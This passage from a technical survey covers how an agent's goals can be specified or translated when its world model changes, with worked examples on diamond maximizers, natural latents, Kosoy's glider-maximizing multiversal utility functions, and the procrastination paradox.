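Both of the corridor agent's models contain corridor cells. De Blanc also imagines a harder case, in which an agent that knows classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, and the definition would then no longer refer to anything.

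Defining utility on observations, as AIXI does, would avoid the problem, but de Blanc rejects this because people who build an agent want it to change the world, not just its inputs.

Yudkowsky (2015) proposed a harder test case in *Diamond maximizer*, an article on the reference site Arbital. The task is to write a program that would turn as much matter as possible into diamond if it had practically unlimited computing power. Diamond is carbon in which each atom is bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. Yudkowsky chose a simple goal so that any remaining difficulty can't come from the complexity of human values.

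The utility function in this proposal adds up the time that every carbon atom spends bonded to four others over the whole history of the universe, so a million such atoms that last ten years contribute ten million atom-years. The definition measures time along each atom's own path, as a clock travelling with the atom would show it. A programmer who knew only Newton's physics would have seen no need to specify this. But clocks that move differently can disagree about how long the diamond lasted, so a goal stated only in atom-years would become ambiguous under relativity.

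Like the goal about lamps, this goal is hard to give to an agent like AIXI because the agent's hypotheses are arbitrary programs. *Ontology identification*, a companion article, therefore tries restricting the agent to hypotheses in a known format. Suppose the agent's programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. They have the agent represent the world as a collection of atoms, each with a number for its type and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. Carbon is type 6, and the utility function counts every type-6 atom bonded to exactly four other type-6 atoms.

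This agent can't adopt nuclear physics, because none of its hypotheses contains a nucleus. When it sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics, the simplest explanation available to it is an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's camera. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the imaginary world that contains this computer, and what it would do in the real world is hard to predict.

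Letting the agent consider quantum worlds wouldn't help if its utility function gave all of them the same value. Suppose the agent is 99.9999% sure that it lives in a quantum world. Its actions make no difference to its utility there, so it would choose them based only on what they would do in the one-in-a-million case that the world is classical.

A sensible agent would conclude that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along, and go on making diamonds. *Ontology identification* calls this utility rebinding and states that nobody has a candidate formula for it. De Blanc's method comes closest, but it needs two models that someone can write out as small matrices.

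Rebinding also involves decisions about value. An agent that discovers neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more of them than ordinary carbon, counts as carbon. Yudkowsky's definition allows any number of neutrons, so it includes carbon-14, but a programmer who had never heard of neutrons couldn't have settled the question. A map based on prediction would probably count carbon-14 as carbon because it forms the same bonds. That would be wrong for someone who wanted diamonds that last, because carbon-14 gradually decays into nitrogen.

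The agent could ask its programmers about cases like this, but it would first have to find the programmers in its new model, and its definition of a programmer may also refer to atoms. Another proposal limits the agent's hypotheses to causal models, so that the goal could refer to whatever causes pictures of diamonds and the agent could repeat that search after each change of model. *Ontology identification* also predicts trouble long before an AI discovers new physics, because an AI that finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds already needs to connect its goal to the new representation. AI safety researcher Abram Demski avoids part of the difficulty by denying that utility has to refer to basic physics.

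### What a human goal points to

An AI that is supposed to pursue human goals must do a similar translation even if its own model never changes. *Values*, a short introduction to the subject, describes AI alignment as a problem about two agents in the same world whose models differ. The corridor agent has an advantage because it has both models. An AI can observe what people do and say, but it doesn't have a copy of their model of the world.

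John Wentworth, who works on the theory of abstraction, described the resulting difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. People care about things like trees, cars and other people's happiness. These are latent variables, which a person infers from their senses but never observes directly. As with Hibbard's dogs, people care about the things themselves. Someone can want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be living happily, even if they will never find out.

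But a latent variable belongs to a model, and the model may be wrong. If someone wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, it isn't clear what an AI should do for that person. Wentworth's problem is to say which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. An AI that uses the person's model inherits the person's mistakes, but the things the person cares about may not appear in a better model.

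Asking people to compare possible worlds doesn't avoid the problem. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures of several worlds, some of which have a genocide under way in a country that rarely makes the news. The person marks down only the worlds where the pictures show mass graves. The AI may conclude that people object to news about genocide rather than to genocide itself. Watching what people do has a similar limitation, because an AI can't learn from their choices how much they care about strangers whom those choices can't affect.

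Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, try to correct for what a person fails to notice. They define a person's ontology as a set of features that a whole history can have to a greater or lesser extent. The value of a history $\xi$ is

$$G(\xi)=\sum_{\omega}\lambda_\omega(\xi)\,R(\omega),$$

where $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$ is the extent to which feature $\omega$ is present and $R(\omega)$ is how much the person likes it. These values don't have to come from rewards for single steps, so "arrived within three moves" can be a feature.

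Suppose a supervisor still thinks the corridor has four cells. They see the agent take four moves to arrive, assume it wasted one, and give it a low mark. If the trainers know what the supervisor believed, they can interpret the mark as a penalty for wasting a move, not for arriving on the fourth move. Lang and Forré prove when such feedback is enough to recover $G$. One sufficient condition is that the supervisor's beliefs about what they observe cover all the combinations of features that can occur.

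Trainers won't usually know a person's exact features either. Lang and Forré show that an AI's features can stand in for them if each human feature is a weighted sum of the AI's features, with fixed weights, in a way that fits the person's beliefs. An AI with separate features for arriving on the first move, the second move and so on can express the three-move deadline by adding the first three. An AI whose only feature is the number of moves can't, because no single weight turns 3, 4 and 5 moves into 1 for meeting the deadline and 0 for missing it. Lang and Forré suggest building the required features from large pretrained models, but their work is theoretical and leaves the experiments to others.

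### When two models must share a concept

Wentworth later looked for concepts that are certain to survive translation. In *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's latent variable must satisfy a condition called mediation, meaning that once the agent knows the variable's value, $X_1$ provides no further information about $X_2$.

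Alice wants a guarantee that Bob's latent variable determines hers, whichever one he has chosen. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee if and only if her variable also satisfies redundancy, which means that one can work it out from either $X_1$ or $X_2$ alone. They call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent.

The condition is sufficient because Bob's variable must capture everything that $X_1$ and $X_2$ have in common, and redundancy makes Alice's variable part of that. It is necessary because Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent variable, which satisfies mediation trivially. Alice's variable must then follow from $X_1$. Bob could also have used $X_2$, so Alice's variable must follow from $X_2$ too.

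Temperature is the main example. Any moderately large part of a gas at equilibrium is enough to estimate the temperature precisely, and once the temperature is known, the details of one part give almost no further information about a distant part. This might help the heat-regulating agent. If its classical and quantum theories predict the same readings for instruments in two parts of the room, and temperature accounts for everything those readings have in common, the agent can find temperature in the quantum theory without finding atoms there.

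The theorem also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell consider someone who flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats the process. Knowing the second batch of flips leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about which side won the first, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's winner.

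The theorem doesn't cover the corridor, because the two models differ on whether three moves lead from one end to the other. Its guarantee applies only to the parts of the world that the old model already predicted correctly. Natural latents also don't always exist, and when one does, somebody still has to discover which word or part of a network stands for it.

In *The Plan* (2025), an annual account of this research, Wentworth writes that we can learn a lot from natural latents about what information a model must carry, but much less about how to represent it or what laws it obeys. A commenter there objects that concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds are built, so a different kind of mind might have no use for them. The objection is serious because these are the concepts people would most want an AI to understand. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a forum post of June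 2026, criticizes the literature for its choice of examples and for connecting them too loosely to the mathematics.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025), which concerns how to organize a description of the world into conceptual parts, leads to a similar conclusion by a different route. Demski's review, *Condensation*, compares its aims and methods to those of natural latents. The main result, as summarized in *Elementary condensation*, is roughly that any two agents who divide up the same data well enough will agree on the concepts in it. An agent in an ontological crisis has usually just received data that didn't fit its old concepts, so this agreement may come too late for a goal it already has.

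### Do trained networks agree?

Wentworth and Lorell also cite evidence that modern neural networks develop similar internal representations. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge on a shared statistical picture of reality as they become more capable. If this is right, a goal that refers to one network's concepts might be fairly easy to translate into another's.

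Later measurements support a weaker claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that making networks deeper or wider can by itself raise the usual similarity scores. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with the score expected by chance, most of the apparent agreement about the overall arrangement of concepts disappeared. Networks still tended to agree about which items are close neighbours, even between images and text, but not about how far apart those neighbours are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) examines relations and distances separately, both among neighbours and across the whole arrangement, and summarises the result in its subtitle as "Structure over Geometry".

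Studies disagree partly because their methods differ. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), which covers dozens of pretrained vision and language models, argues that researchers have been testing for different kinds of agreement between models. It also reports that the training procedure and objective determine which kinds independently trained models reliably reach. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, dispute the broader idea that all sufficiently capable systems converge on universal representations of reality.

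If two networks place the same concepts near each other, familiar neighbours could help an AI locate a concept such as diamond in the unfamiliar one. But a utility function has to give every history a number, so it also matters where a concept ends. Two networks could both place carbon-14 diamond next to ordinary diamond and still differ on whether a universe full of carbon-14 diamond contains any diamond.

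## The glider maximizer: one utility function for every possible universe

An agent would never have to translate its goal if the goal covered every possible world from the start. The goal would have to cover all of them, because an agent can't calculate an expected utility if some possible histories have no utility. For example, if the corridor agent assigns probability 0.7 to a corridor of four cells and 0.3 to worlds without any corridor, its utility function has to assign utilities to histories of those worlds too.

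Vanessa Kosoy tries to construct such a function in *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*. She takes her range of universes from the physicist Tegmark, whose *Parallel Universes* (2003) sorts theories of parallel universes into four levels. She uses the fourth, which she describes as containing all mathematical models. Her argument doesn't require these universes to exist, since they can be the ones an agent might live in.

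### The Game of Life

Kosoy's example is an agent that wants gliders, which are small moving patterns in the Game of Life. The mathematician John Conway invented this game, and Gardner (1970) introduced it in a column on recreational mathematics. Its world is an endless grid of square cells, each live or dead, and each cell has eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones. All cells change together at each step:

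- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live.
- Every other cell is dead at the next step.

A glider has five live cells. In four steps it goes through four shapes and returns to the first, one cell further down and one further right:

```
Step 0     Step 1     Step 2     Step 3     Step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
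. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

The reference page *Glider* gives its speed as a quarter of the fastest possible, which is one cell per step.

### Counting gliders in one universe

Kosoy's agent is at first a pattern in the grid. Let $V$ be the region it can influence, which grows by one cell in every direction at each step. The agent's utility for a history $h$ is

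$$U_G(h)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta^{t}\,n(h,t),$$

where $n(h,t)$ is the number of gliders in $V$ at step $t$ and $\beta$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

At $\beta = 1/2$, one glider that lasts forever is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. Suppose the agent could destroy it at step 1 to produce three gliders that last forever from step 3. That history is worth 1 + 3 × (1/8 + 1/16 + …) = 1.75, so the agent leaves the glider alone. At $\beta = 0.9$, the totals are 10 and about 22.9, so the agent destroys it.

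The discount also keeps the total finite. If $V$ starts as a 10 by 10 square, it has 100 cells at step 0, 144 at step 1 and 196 at step 2. At $\beta = 1/2$ the discounted number of cells adds up to 304 over all steps. There can't be more gliders than cells, so the discounted number of gliders is at most 304.

### Extending the goal to other universes

Kosoy wants the agent to look for the Game of Life in whatever universe it inhabits, for example in a computer running the game, and to make gliders there. The agent shouldn't assume that it lives in the Game of Life.

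She represents a universe as an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. Such sequences can capture everything an agent could notice if it perceives only a finite number of bits in any finite time. She fixes an encoding $f$, which turns every history of the cells in $V$ into a sequence and every sequence back into a history. For the square above, the first 100 bits might give the cells at step 0 and the next 144 the cells at step 1. The encoding covers all histories, including those that break the rules of the game.

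For a sequence $x$, let $W$ be the part of the decoded history in which the cells obey the rules. Written out from Kosoy's definitions, the utility is

$$U(x)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta^{t}\,\big[\,n_W(t)-\alpha\,b(t)\,\big].$$

Here $n_W(t)$ is the number of gliders inside $W$ at step $t$, $b(t)$ is the number of cells in $V$ that break the rules at that step, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. With $\beta = 1/2$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, five histories score as follows:

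| History | From gliders | Penalty | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| One glider forever, no rules broken | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| The same, but a stray cell comes alive at step 1 and then dies | 2 | 0.05 | 1.95 |
| The same, but a second glider appears from nothing at step 1 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Every cell dead at every step | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every cell decided by a coin toss at every step | about 0 | about 10.2 | about −10.2 |

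In the third history, the new glider's five cells break the rules at step 1, so it starts to count at step 2. The gain is 0.5 and the penalty is 2.5$\alpha$, so creating a glider from nothing increases utility if $\alpha$ is below 0.2. No agent inside the game could do this, but an agent in our universe could edit the memory of a computer that runs the game.

The last two rows contain almost no gliders, yet the agent strongly prefers the first. It therefore has preferences even about universes that have nothing to do with the game, and would rather they were blank than noisy. Kosoy also considered giving lawless cells no utility, or penalizing only the boundary around them.

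### Weighing the universes

The expected utility is an average over all sequences,

$$\mathbb{E}[U]=\int U(x)\,d\mu(x),$$

where $\mu$ is the Solomonoff prior that AIXI uses. AIXI's programs output what the agent observes, while Kosoy's output a whole universe, and no fixed relation connects the sequence to anyone's observations.

Suppose a program of 1,000 bits simulates our physics, and 50 more bits find a computer running the Game of Life and print its cells in the format that $f$ requires. The combined 1,050-bit program outputs a Game of Life history, so that history counts, with a weight of 2<sup>−1050</sup>. A program that runs the game directly might need only 100 bits, which would give its history a far greater weight.

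The greater weight doesn't matter if the agent can't affect that history. Kosoy's agent follows updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed. It keeps the original weights whatever it sees, and chooses the policy with the best expected result over all universes. Its action after seeing a computer on a desk affects only universes where some copy of it sees the same thing, so all other histories add the same amount to every option.

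Kosoy assumes that the utility function is bounded, because otherwise the average might not exist. If the utilities that a program can calculate have no upper limit, then for any $n$ some program outputs the first universe it finds with a utility above $n^2$. That program needs about $\log_2 n$ bits to specify $n$, plus a fixed number for the search, so its weight is roughly proportional to $1/n$. It therefore contributes at least a constant times $n$ to the average, which grows without limit as $n$ increases.

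One commenter doubted that a human utility function would be bounded in a universe where people could live forever. Kosoy replied that a bounded function can still give eternal life a finite bonus over any finite lifespan.

### Changing the encoding

The choice of $f$ looks arbitrary. Kosoy gives three examples of encodings, which decode the bits 1, 0, 1, 1 differently:

| Encoding | Decoded cells |
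|---|---|
| 1 means live | live, dead, live, live |
| 0 means live | dead, live, dead, dead |
| A cell is live if the number of 1s so far is odd | live, live, dead, live |

If a program can output a history in one format, a slightly longer program can output it in another by running the first program and translating the result. If the translator takes $K$ bits, changing the encoding changes each history's weight by a factor of at most about $2^K$, or about 4,096 for a 12-bit translator.

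A commenter considered $2^K$ a large factor and pointed out that evidence can't correct it. In ordinary prediction, an agent with a poor prior makes only a limited number of mistakes, because observations eventually outweigh the prior. But an agent can't learn from observations whether its utility function gives the right universes enough weight. A factor of 4,096 can easily reverse a decision if an action creates gliders in one universe and destroys them in another.

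The commenter then described an encoding that would control the agent. The encoding takes any silly rule for responding to observations and gives shorter sequences of instructions to the histories in which the agent follows that rule. An encoding only slightly more complex than the rule could make the agent follow the rule in most realistic situations.

Kosoy agreed that this was possible but replied that the Solomonoff prior has the same weakness, since a universal Turing machine that forces the silly behaviour is about as complex as an encoding that does so. The reply shows that the encoding adds no new kind of arbitrariness. But AIXI's dogmatic priors already showed how much harm a bad machine can do, so someone still has to choose a sensible machine and format.

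### Why a steep discount has little effect

At $\beta = 1/2$, a glider at step 1,000,000 is discounted by a factor of 2<sup>−1,000,000</sup>, but the same glider can count for far more in another sequence. Suppose a program outputs this universe, and 30 more bits make it leave out the first million steps. The longer program outputs a sequence in which the glider appears at step 0 and counts in full. That sequence has 2<sup>−30</sup>, or about a billionth, of the original's weight.

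Adding up all such shortened versions gives an effective discount of

$$D(t)=\sum_{T=0}^{t}2^{-K(T)}\,\beta^{\,t-T},$$

where $T$ is the number of steps left out and $K(T)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs the number $T$. Since even a large number takes few bits to write down, $D(t)$ falls very slowly. Kosoy believes that it falls more slowly than any discount that a program can calculate and whose total is finite.

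Designers therefore can't make this agent short-sighted by lowering $\beta$. An AI whose utility function appears to ignore everything after next week would still care about later centuries, because each one begins some other sequence. The result depends on the agent weighting all sequences by their programs, so it doesn't apply to an agent that is certain where its history begins.

### Finding gliders in physics

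Another objection was that the formula hides most of the difficulty. Physics doesn't contain a list of cells, so something has to recognize that certain voltages in a computer represent them. If $f$ does this, the real problem is defining $f$. If the programs do it, they may model physics without ever representing gliders, or may represent gliders differently from the way people do. Requiring an exact match would be no better, because a single cosmic ray could break the match, and some random noise could pass for a history of the game.

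Kosoy answers that $f$ is only a format and that the search happens in the sum over programs, where every short program that extracts cells from a physical universe already has its share of the weight. The penalty also handles cosmic rays, since a stray cell at step 1 lowers the value in the table by 0.05 and leaves the rest of the history intact. Noise is less of a problem than it seems, because a program that turns unrelated noise into a chosen history of 10,000 cells generally has to contain about 10,000 bits of instructions.

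The commenter preferred to give the agent's hypotheses access to a ready-made Game of Life simulator and look for gliders in the hypotheses that used it to predict well. But a hypothesis could contain its own simulator instead, and the commenter acknowledged serious flaws in both incentives that might prevent this.

Kosoy continued the series under her forum name. Squark (2015), in *The Role of Physics in UDT*, considers an agent that has learned a physical theory and wants to use it as a shortcut. The agent can't just apply $U$ to the theory's predictions, because the theory describes the world in its own format. It also has to include short translators:

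$$\mathbb{E}[U]\approx C+\sum_{r}2^{-|r|}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim T}\big[U(r(y))\big].$$

Here $T$ is the theory, $y$ is a universe as the theory describes it, and $r$ is a translator of length $|r|$. The constant $C$ stands for universes where the theory is false. If the theory uses 0 for a live cell and the utility function uses 1, the translator that reverses every bit should influence the agent's choices the most. This requires a small $\alpha$, because otherwise the agent may care more about reducing the number of broken rules in the unreversed version.

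De Blanc's method searches for one good translation between two models, whereas this one uses all the short translations at once. It needs no search, but it doesn't resolve the hard cases. If two translations of the same length differ on what counts as carbon, the agent gives both answers equal weight.

Kosoy suggests that a utility function for human preferences would have the same form, with the game replaced by the model of people, emotions and relationships that humans are born with or acquire as children. The agent would then care about anything that a short program can translate into that model, including biological humans and computer emulations of their brains. This utility function would be harder to specify than the one for the Game of Life. The game's rules fit in three lines, and anyone can check whether a cell obeys them, but nobody has written down the human model, and it probably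 contains no exact laws that a region of the universe either obeys or breaks.

### Should simpler places matter more?

Dai, who took part in the discussion of *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, questioned the weights. Suppose a program can specify step 10<sup>100</sup> in 20 bits, while a typical number of that size needs 333 bits. The agent then cares about what happens at step 10<sup>100</sup> about 10<sup>94</sup> times as much as about a typical step around the same time, only because the number 10<sup>100</sup> has a short description.

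Kosoy thinks a penalty like this is needed because otherwise the agent's utility would depend mostly on Boltzmann brains, minds that form briefly by chance in a vast universe. Dai replied, "Sure, we need some kind of penalty, but why this penalty?" He suggested that complexity may only limit how much a finite being *can* care about each place, without determining how much it *should* care. He found the Solomonoff weights plausible mainly because he knew of no good alternative.

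To make the weights more intuitive, Kosoy imagined a universal Turing machine that runs on random input and prints universes. Segments that are easy to specify would often appear at the start of its output. Dai asked how anyone could know that reality is like this, or which machine it uses. He also asked why only the output should matter. A machine that prints a universe from step 10<sup>100</sup> onwards still has to calculate the earlier steps, and someone who cared about everything in that hidden calculation would care much less about the printed part.

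Kosoy admitted that the question about the choice of machine is easier to answer on a different view, that only the product of weight and utility is meaningful. Doubling a universe's weight and halving its utility leaves every decision unchanged. On that view, the weights are part of the agent's values, so they need no justification from physics, but they can no longer be called uniquely correct.

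They also disagreed about universes that no program can output, all of which have zero weight. Suppose explorers find an alien device that seems to report correctly whether any given program will ever stop, something no program can do in general. Dai thought enough successful tests should make people increasingly confident that the device is genuine. Kosoy replied that some powerful but computable theory could always explain the answers so far. She added that if a program's confidence in a sequence approaches certainty when that sequence is true, and approaches zero when any other sequence is true, then some program can output that sequence. Dai still didn't want developers to build the assumption that some program can output the universe into an AI that could never reason its way out of it.

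### Preferences over execution histories

In his own account of updateless decision theory, Dai lists all programs that could be worlds as $P_1, P_2, \dots$. An execution history $E_i$ is the complete record of what happens when $P_i$ runs, including the internal steps that never reach the output. The agent's preferences are a utility function over the whole list,

$$U(E_1, E_2, E_3, \dots).$$

This is more general than Kosoy's average. Suppose there are only two worlds, and an agent wants at least one of them to contain a glider:

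| Glider in world 1 | Glider in world 2 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 |
| yes | no | 1 |
| no | yes | 1 |
| yes | yes | 1 |

No weighted sum of separate utilities for the two worlds can produce this table, because the first and last rows would have to add up to the same total as the middle two. No sum of rewards can express the lamp rule for the same reason. Kosoy's function scores each universe separately, so it can't express a preference about one universe that depends on what happens in another.

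Dai's version also changes what the agent is uncertain about. If every program runs, the agent knows the laws of the whole collection and is uncertain only about which programs contain it. Dai conceded that the form is so general that it seems of little use for deciding, for example, how to merge several people's preferences. The function would also need a compressed description, since the list never ends. Kosoy's formula is one candidate for that description, with a definite rule for what to look for in each universe.

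### Locating preferences in a cellular automaton

Kosoy and Dai both start from an agent whose goal is given. But a physical universe contains only matter, and we have to work out which parts of it have preferences. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2018) tries to do this for cellular automata, the family of grid worlds that includes the Game of Life. Preference utilitarianism is the ethical view that one should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible.

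A structure is any finite set of cells together with their states. For a structure $s$ that exists at step $i$, Oesterheld treats each utility function $u$ over whole histories as a hypothesis about what someone who chose the structure was trying to achieve. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each hypothesis:

$$P(u\mid s@i)=\frac{P(s@i\mid u)\,P(u)}{P(s@i)}.$$

$P(s@i\mid u)$ is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximize $u$ would place that structure there at that step. $P(u)$ is higher for simpler functions. Suppose a pattern keeps emitting gliders, and there are only two hypotheses:

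| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of choosing the pattern | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants gliders | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.0020 | 0.69 |
| Indifferent to everything | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.31 |

The structure's welfare is the average of the utilities, weighted by these probabilities. If a history has a utility of 10 for the first hypothesis and 0 for the second, the structure's welfare is 6.9.

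Oesterheld's method gives a partial answer to Shah's example of the twitching robot, whose behaviour fits a utility function made to match it. Someone who wanted exactly LRR would choose it with certainty, while an indifferent chooser would pick it one time in eight. Specifying LRR takes three extra bits, which divides that hypothesis's prior by eight, so the two explanations tie. If stating the goal takes any further bits, indifference becomes the more probable explanation. The method also avoids concluding that everything wants to increase disorder. Almost any structure would serve that goal equally well, so finding a particular one is no evidence of the goal.

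The utility functions cover entire histories, including what happened before the structure existed. Oesterheld includes the past because of Newcomb's paradox, in which a predictor has already acted on a forecast of the agent's choice, so the past can depend on what the agent does now. Including the step $i$ lets two identical structures at different times each care about themselves. Without it, they would have to share a single utility function, and neither could care about its own happiness without caring equally about the other's.

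Total welfare adds up the welfare of every structure at every step. In the Game of Life, every finite set of cells is a structure, so a square of 10 by 10 cells contains 2<sup>100</sup> overlapping structures, and the same pattern may count many times with slightly different edges. The sum may also be infinite or depend on the order of addition. Because $u$ and $2u$ express the same preferences but contribute different amounts, the formula also needs a way to compare utilities between individuals. Oesterheld doesn't claim to solve that problem and leaves the two prior distributions open, so the formula doesn't yet determine which of two histories is better.

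## The button that can always be pressed later: infinite histories

The glider maximizer can rank endless histories because its discount makes later gliders count less. Without a discount, even a goal about a single button can go wrong if histories never end.

In the procrastination paradox, an agent may press a button at any of infinitely many steps. Every history in which it presses at least once has a utility of 1, and the history in which it never presses has a utility of 0. At any step, the agent can wait and still get 1 by pressing at the next step. But if it waits at every step, it never presses the button and gets 0.

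A deadline would solve the problem. With only ten steps, the agent would lose its only point by waiting at the tenth, so an agent that plans backwards from the end presses by then. A small risk would also solve it. If the button has a 1% chance of breaking between steps, waiting lowers the agent's expected utility from 1 to at most 0.99, so it presses immediately. Even tossing a coin at every step to decide whether to press works, since the chance of ten waits in a row is 1 in 1,024 and the chance of waiting forever is zero. The agent in the paradox has no deadline and a perfectly reliable button, and it breaks every tie in favour of waiting.

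The procrastination paradox matters for AIs that build successors and have to trust them, because that trust can give each one a reason to leave the button to the next. Imagine an endless line of such AIs, each following the rule "press unless you can prove that a later AI will press". The first AI knows that the second follows the same rule, so the second will either press or wait, and it will wait only if it has proved that a later AI will press. If the first AI trusts the second's proofs, it concludes that someone will press later in either case, so it waits. Since the line has no last AI, every AI in it can reason the same way, and none of them presses.

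### Later and later presses

*Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* attributes the paradox to the utility function. We can write a history as a string of digits, with 1 for a step at which the agent presses the button and 0 for a step at which it waits. Pressing only at step 1 gives 1000…, only at step 2 gives 0100…, and only at step 3 gives 0010…. The history with a single press at step *n* matches 0000… for the first *n* − 1 steps. As *n* grows, the two agree for more and more steps, so the histories converge to 0000…, in which the agent never presses. Every history with a single press has a utility of 1, but 0000… has a utility of 0.

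Kosoy therefore requires utility functions to be upper semicontinuous. If the histories $h_1, h_2, h_3, \dots$ converge to $h$, then

$$U(h) \ge \limsup_{n\to\infty} U(h_n).$$

The right side is the highest value that the utilities keep coming close to, however far along the series one goes. If the utilities converge to a single value, the right side is that value. The condition therefore allows utility to jump up at the limit but not down. The button function violates it by jumping down from 1 to 0.

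Kosoy claims that this requirement resolves the paradox in the precise sense used in a 2013 work by Yudkowsky, but leaves out the proof. The argument is short for a single agent in a predictable world. Suppose the agent never takes an action that rules out every history worth at least $v$. After any number of steps, some history worth at least $v$ still agrees with everything that has happened so far. These histories converge to the one that actually occurs, which must then be worth at least $v$ too. This argument doesn't cover the line of AIs that reason about each other's proofs.

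### Discounting the press, or rewarding delay

Two other utility functions show what the condition does. One penalizes delay, assigning 0.9<sup>*n*</sup> to a first press at step *n*. The other rewards delay, assigning 1 − 2<sup>−*n*</sup> to the same press. Both assign 0 to never pressing.

| First press | Original function | Discounted | Rewards delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
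| Step 2 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Step 3 | 1 | 0.729 | 0.875 |
| Step 10 | 1 | 0.349 | 0.999 |
| Step 100 | 1 | 0.00003 | almost 1 |
| Value approached as *n* grows | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The discounted function satisfies the condition because the value of a press shrinks towards 0 the longer the agent waits, and never pressing is worth 0. The agent does best by pressing at step 1.

The function that rewards delay has no best choice. Pressing at step 10 is better than pressing at step 9, step 11 is better still, and never pressing is worst. Choosing the step at random doesn't help, since every history is worth less than 1 and the agent can always get closer to 1 by waiting longer. The agent could decide that 0.999 is good enough and press at step 10, but then it isn't maximizing utility. If never pressing were worth 1 instead of 0, the function would be upper semicontinuous and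 the best choice would be never to press.

If only finitely many things can happen at each step, an upper semicontinuous function has a best history. The original function also has best histories, since pressing the button at any step earns the full point. Its defect is that an agent can have the full point available at every step and still never earn it.

### What the condition excludes

The condition excludes goals that require something to happen eventually, but by no particular deadline. An agent has such a goal if it assigns 1 to every history in which people someday reach another star and 0 to the rest.

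A rule that something must never happen is acceptable. If an agent gets 1 for never pressing the button and 0 otherwise, the histories with later and later presses all have utility 0, and utility jumps to 1 at their limit, the history in which the agent never presses it. The lamp rule "once on, never off again" is acceptable for the same reason, even if the lamp's history has infinitely many moments. Computer scientists who verify software make a similar distinction between safety properties (nothing bad ever happens) and liveness properties (something good eventually happens).

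Kosoy's finite bonus for eternal life is also an upward jump. A life of $T$ years is worth $1-e^{-T/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is a constant, and an endless life is worth 2. If $\tau$ is 100 years, a century is worth 0.63, a thousand years is worth almost 1, and every finite life is worth less than 1. The condition allows this preference, but it rules out wanting to live as long as possible while dreading living forever, even though that isn't obviously foolish.

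The condition also makes some decisions easier. Dai asked how an agent could decide whether to invest in a search for a fast method of solving a class of hard problems, when no program can compute the probability that the search will ever end. Kosoy replied that the agent only needs to judge whether the search can succeed by some finite time, because a later success wouldn't be worth the investment. This follows from upper semicontinuity, which requires the advantage of succeeding over never succeeding to shrink towards zero as the success comes later.

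### A lottery that is worse than itself

Kosoy also requires utility to be bounded. Upper semicontinuity already sets an upper bound, because some history is best, but it doesn't set a lower one. Suppose never pressing is worth 0 and a first press at step *n* is worth −3<sup>*n*</sup>. This function is upper semicontinuous because it jumps up at the limit, but it has no lower bound.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* shows that, under some further assumptions, every policy has undefined expected utility if the agent's utility is unbounded and its hypotheses include all computable functions. The forum post *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* derives a contradiction without assuming a utility function. Its argument uses outcomes that keep getting better, but it also works with outcomes that keep getting worse.

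Suppose a lottery gives "never" with probability 1/2, a press at step 1 with probability 1/4, a press at step 2 with probability 1/8, and so on. We can replace every prize with a worse one. "Never", worth 0, becomes a fair coin toss between "never" and step 1, and the toss is worth −1.5. A press at step 1, worth −3, becomes a fair toss between "never" and step 2, and that toss is worth −4.5. Every later step is treated in the same way. The new lottery should be worse than the old one. But "never" now has probability 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2, step 1 has 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, step 2 has 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, and so on. These are the original probabilities, so the lottery would have to be worse than itself.

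One way out is to deny that a lottery gets worse when each of its infinitely many prizes gets worse. Another is to restrict the probabilities. A commenter on the post argues that unbounded utilities are fine if extreme outcomes are unlikely enough for the expected utility to exist. Kosoy's agent still needs the bound, because its Solomonoff prior makes extreme outcomes too likely.

### What a program can learn from part of a history

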